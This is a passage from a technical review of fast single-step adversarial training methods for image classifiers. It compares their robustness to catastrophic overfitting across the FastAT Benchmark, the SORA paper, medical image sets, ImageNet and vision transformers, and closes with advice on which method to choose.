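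On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its maximum for all but a few early batches, so adaptation can't explain SORA's results there. Adaptation did matter on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% with the full method and 17.23% without the adaptive step. Removing the random sampling of step lengths lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points, although *SORA* also emphasises varying them.

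The cosine between g and g′ can also provide early warning of catastrophic overfitting in other single-step methods. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. GradAlign's measure began to fall at the same time, but the cosine requires almost no extra computation.

### Changing the weights

Pan's method lets the collapse begin and then undoes it. After each update, training adjusts a running average of the weights, w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. With p for the current accuracy and b for the best so far, the rule is

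if b − p > 8 percentage points, then w ← w̄

There are at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. They take no extra computation if the team already runs PGD after each epoch to choose a checkpoint. However, Pan combined them with a new training loss that includes NuAT's penalty and needs three forward passes. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the quickest of the strong single-step methods and about 2 for PGD.

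Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the reset rule, all four reached 50.2% to 50.6%. The resets can explain the improvement in only one of the two collapsed runs, because the other never triggered a reset. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run can change which seeds collapse, so chance may explain the difference.

A controlled comparison of two runs with the same seed gives better evidence. The runs were identical up to epoch 18. The run with a threshold of 8 points reset the weights in time and reached 50.61%. The run with a threshold of 10 reset them an epoch later, when the average had already drifted, and ended at 7.94%. The method also needs the average to stay robust, and on plain FGSM training it reached only 38.34%.

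### The FastAT Benchmark

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and extra techniques differ. *FastAT Benchmark*, by Pan and Xin Yao, reimplements over twenty methods in one codebase. It uses an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. Every run lasts 100 epochs without extra data, and each method has three seeds. The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with standard deviations:

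| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Memory, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 1,996 | 4.6 GB |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 1,902 | 4.6 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 1,941 | 4.6 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 5,612 | 6.8 GB |
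| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 1,824 | 6.6 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 2,647 | 18.6 GB |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 2,605 | 4.6 GB |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 2,937 | 6.6 GB |
| SSAT | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 18.83 ± 0.73% | 11.94 ± 0.12% | 2,121 | 4.6 GB |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 4.5 GB |
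| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 7,027 | 4.6 GB |

LIET is meant to remove information about the correct label from the training procedure. FGSM-RS-CS adds a term that stabilises the loss during training. Small differences in running time mean little, since plain FGSM took longer than FGSM-RS even though it does slightly less computation.

PGD with weight averaging is the fair baseline for the fast methods. The benchmark lists PGD with and without averaging, despite its stated policy of using averaging for every method, and the two results differ by more than 6 points on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, 15 of the 19 fast methods beat plain PGD, but none beats PGD with averaging. LIET comes within half a point of it and takes 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is 0.11 points ahead, but that difference is too small to rank the two methods with three seeds.

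NuAT's results show why one dataset isn't enough to compare methods. It has the best result of any fast method on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. The strength of its penalty is a likely cause. When Pan used a similar penalty in his own method on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 11.2% at the strength that had worked on CIFAR-10 and about 26% at a quarter of that strength.

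Testing with PGD alone isn't enough, as the benchmark's results for SSAT show. SSAT is the benchmark's name for the method of Kim and colleagues, which chooses a step length for each image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.46% under 50-step PGD and 38.33% under AutoAttack, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 6 points for LIET and less than 4 for PGD training with averaging. The training settings may contribute to SSAT's gap, because Jia and colleagues tested the same method with their own settings and found a gap of only 2 points.

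### What the benchmark hides

For each run, the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so if a model collapses at epoch 20, the table reports its accuracy from before the collapse. This explains how plain FGSM can score 37.28% with a standard deviation of only 0.30. The same rule would hide the collapse in Jia and colleagues' FGSM-RS run, which had 37.07% accuracy at its best checkpoint and 0.00% at its last. Pan studied averaged weights in 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, all taken from the benchmark's own training logs.

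The mean and standard deviation for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10, 43.09 ± 5.33%, would fit two runs near 46% and one near 37%, the level of plain FGSM. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.46 ± 25.27%, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. If so, choosing the checkpoint by its PGD accuracy failed to protect the run near 3%.

Pan also helped develop LIET, three other methods in the comparison and one of the benchmark's attacks. The default settings may suit his methods better than others, though this doesn't invalidate the results, and the code is public. The benchmark's result for FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10 is close to the 49.00% that Jia and colleagues reported. LIET needs a similar check by other researchers.

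*SORA* provides a second comparison, though by developers promoting their own method. Its baseline results appear to come from models at the end of training, since plain FGSM scores 0% on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for another 18-layer residual network. TissueMNIST is a second set of medical images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
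|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.48% | 0.00% | 14.95% | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 20.67% | 14.79% | 0.77% | 15.51% |
| NuAT | 45.90% | 22.13% | 10.32% | 10.43% | 9.91% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 21.75% | 15.77% | 1.90% | 48.15% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 15.38% | 35.54% | 47.06% |
| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 40.84% | 46.75% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 22.88% | – | 50.70% | 48.56% |

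FGSM-RS collapsed on three of these datasets, and N-FGSM lost nearly all its robustness on PathMNIST. NuAT did well on CIFAR-100 in this comparison, but averaged only 18.60 ± 19.21% on CIFAR-10 with a standard ResNet-18. NuAT's failures depend on the network and training settings as well as the data.

SORA's strength is that it avoided collapse everywhere with one group of settings. But the full results don't support the paper's claim that SORA alone matches or beats the best fast methods in every case. On Tiny-ImageNet with a wider network, for example, SORA reached 14.31% and N-FGSM 16.58%. SORA's tuning also included experiments on PathMNIST, where it has its largest advantage, but none on TissueMNIST, where N-FGSM was slightly better.

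### Which method to use

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, even plain FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting at budgets up to about 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the simplest methods are usually enough at these small budgets. FGSM-RS is a reasonable choice here if a team tracks PGD accuracy during training. N-FGSM takes about the same time and gives more protection against catastrophic overfitting, but probably loses some clean accuracy.

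At ε = 8/255 on small photographs, LIET and FGSM-PGI have the best record across the benchmark's three datasets. LIET is the better choice when memory is limited, because FGSM-PGI needs four times as much on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM uses as little memory as LIET and is easier to add to an existing training loop, since it only changes the noise and removes a clipping step.

Teams with very little computing time can use N-FGSM or FGSM-RS-CS. Tuning also takes time. PGD with averaging takes as long as 2.7 LIET runs on CIFAR-10, so trying three LIET settings cancels out the time saved.

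The benchmark doesn't cover budgets above 8/255. N-FGSM is the best single-step candidate for those budgets because de Jorge and colleagues designed it for them. PGD-10 is safer, but PGD-2 can collapse at 16/255, so it isn't a reliable substitute.

PGD-2 is more useful as a check on unfamiliar data at moderate budgets, since it stayed robust on both medical datasets. If a single-step method does much worse than PGD-2 on a new dataset, the single-step method's settings probably don't suit the data.

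When a failed run would be expensive, PGD with weight averaging is the best choice. Its standard deviation was at most 0.17 points on all three benchmark datasets. LIET and FGSM-PGI were about as consistent, but three seeds can't rule out an occasional collapse. Pan points out that even four successful runs of his own method are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

For any of these methods, a team should test both the best and the last checkpoint with AutoAttack. If only the best checkpoint is robust, the method delayed the collapse instead of preventing it, and a longer run or another seed may do worse.

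### Larger images and vision transformers

Evidence on full-size ImageNet images is thinner. Jia and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network in 2022 with the version of FGSM-PGI that reuses the previous batch's perturbations. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD:

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 48.67% | 32.66% | 0.00% | 44.5 |
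| FGSM-PGI, previous batch | 49.10% | 34.93% | 14.33% | 63.7 |
| Free training, m = 4 | 48.28% | 33.08% | 12.92% | 127.7 |

The choice of method made little difference at the two smaller budgets. At 8/255, FGSM-PGI avoided the collapse, but the model's robust accuracy was still low. Testing with AutoAttack might give an even lower figure.

In 2026, *SORA* reported results on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% for FGSM, 15.52% for N-FGSM and 18.56% for SORA, which also had the highest clean accuracy, 57.26%. Each figure comes from a single run. The comparison has no PGD-trained model, so it doesn't show how much robustness the faster training loses.

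The same paper also reports results for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with plain FGSM didn't collapse and reached 21.91% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 21.71% for SORA and 22.21% for both FGSM-RS and PGD-2. The paper presents such results as a sign that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting, as earlier work had suggested. However, these transformers have about half the robust accuracy of residual networks on the same data.

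On PathMNIST, most single-step methods failed on the transformer too. The FGSM-trained model had 82.40% accuracy under FGSM but 8.02% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack accuracy was 7.47% after training with N-FGSM, 25.74% with SORA and 43.09% with PGD-2. Two other methods produced models with exactly 18.64% accuracy on clean images and under every attack, which suggests that they gave every image the same label. Such a model is useless, even though its AutoAttack accuracy is higher than that of the transformers trained with FGSM and N-FGSM.
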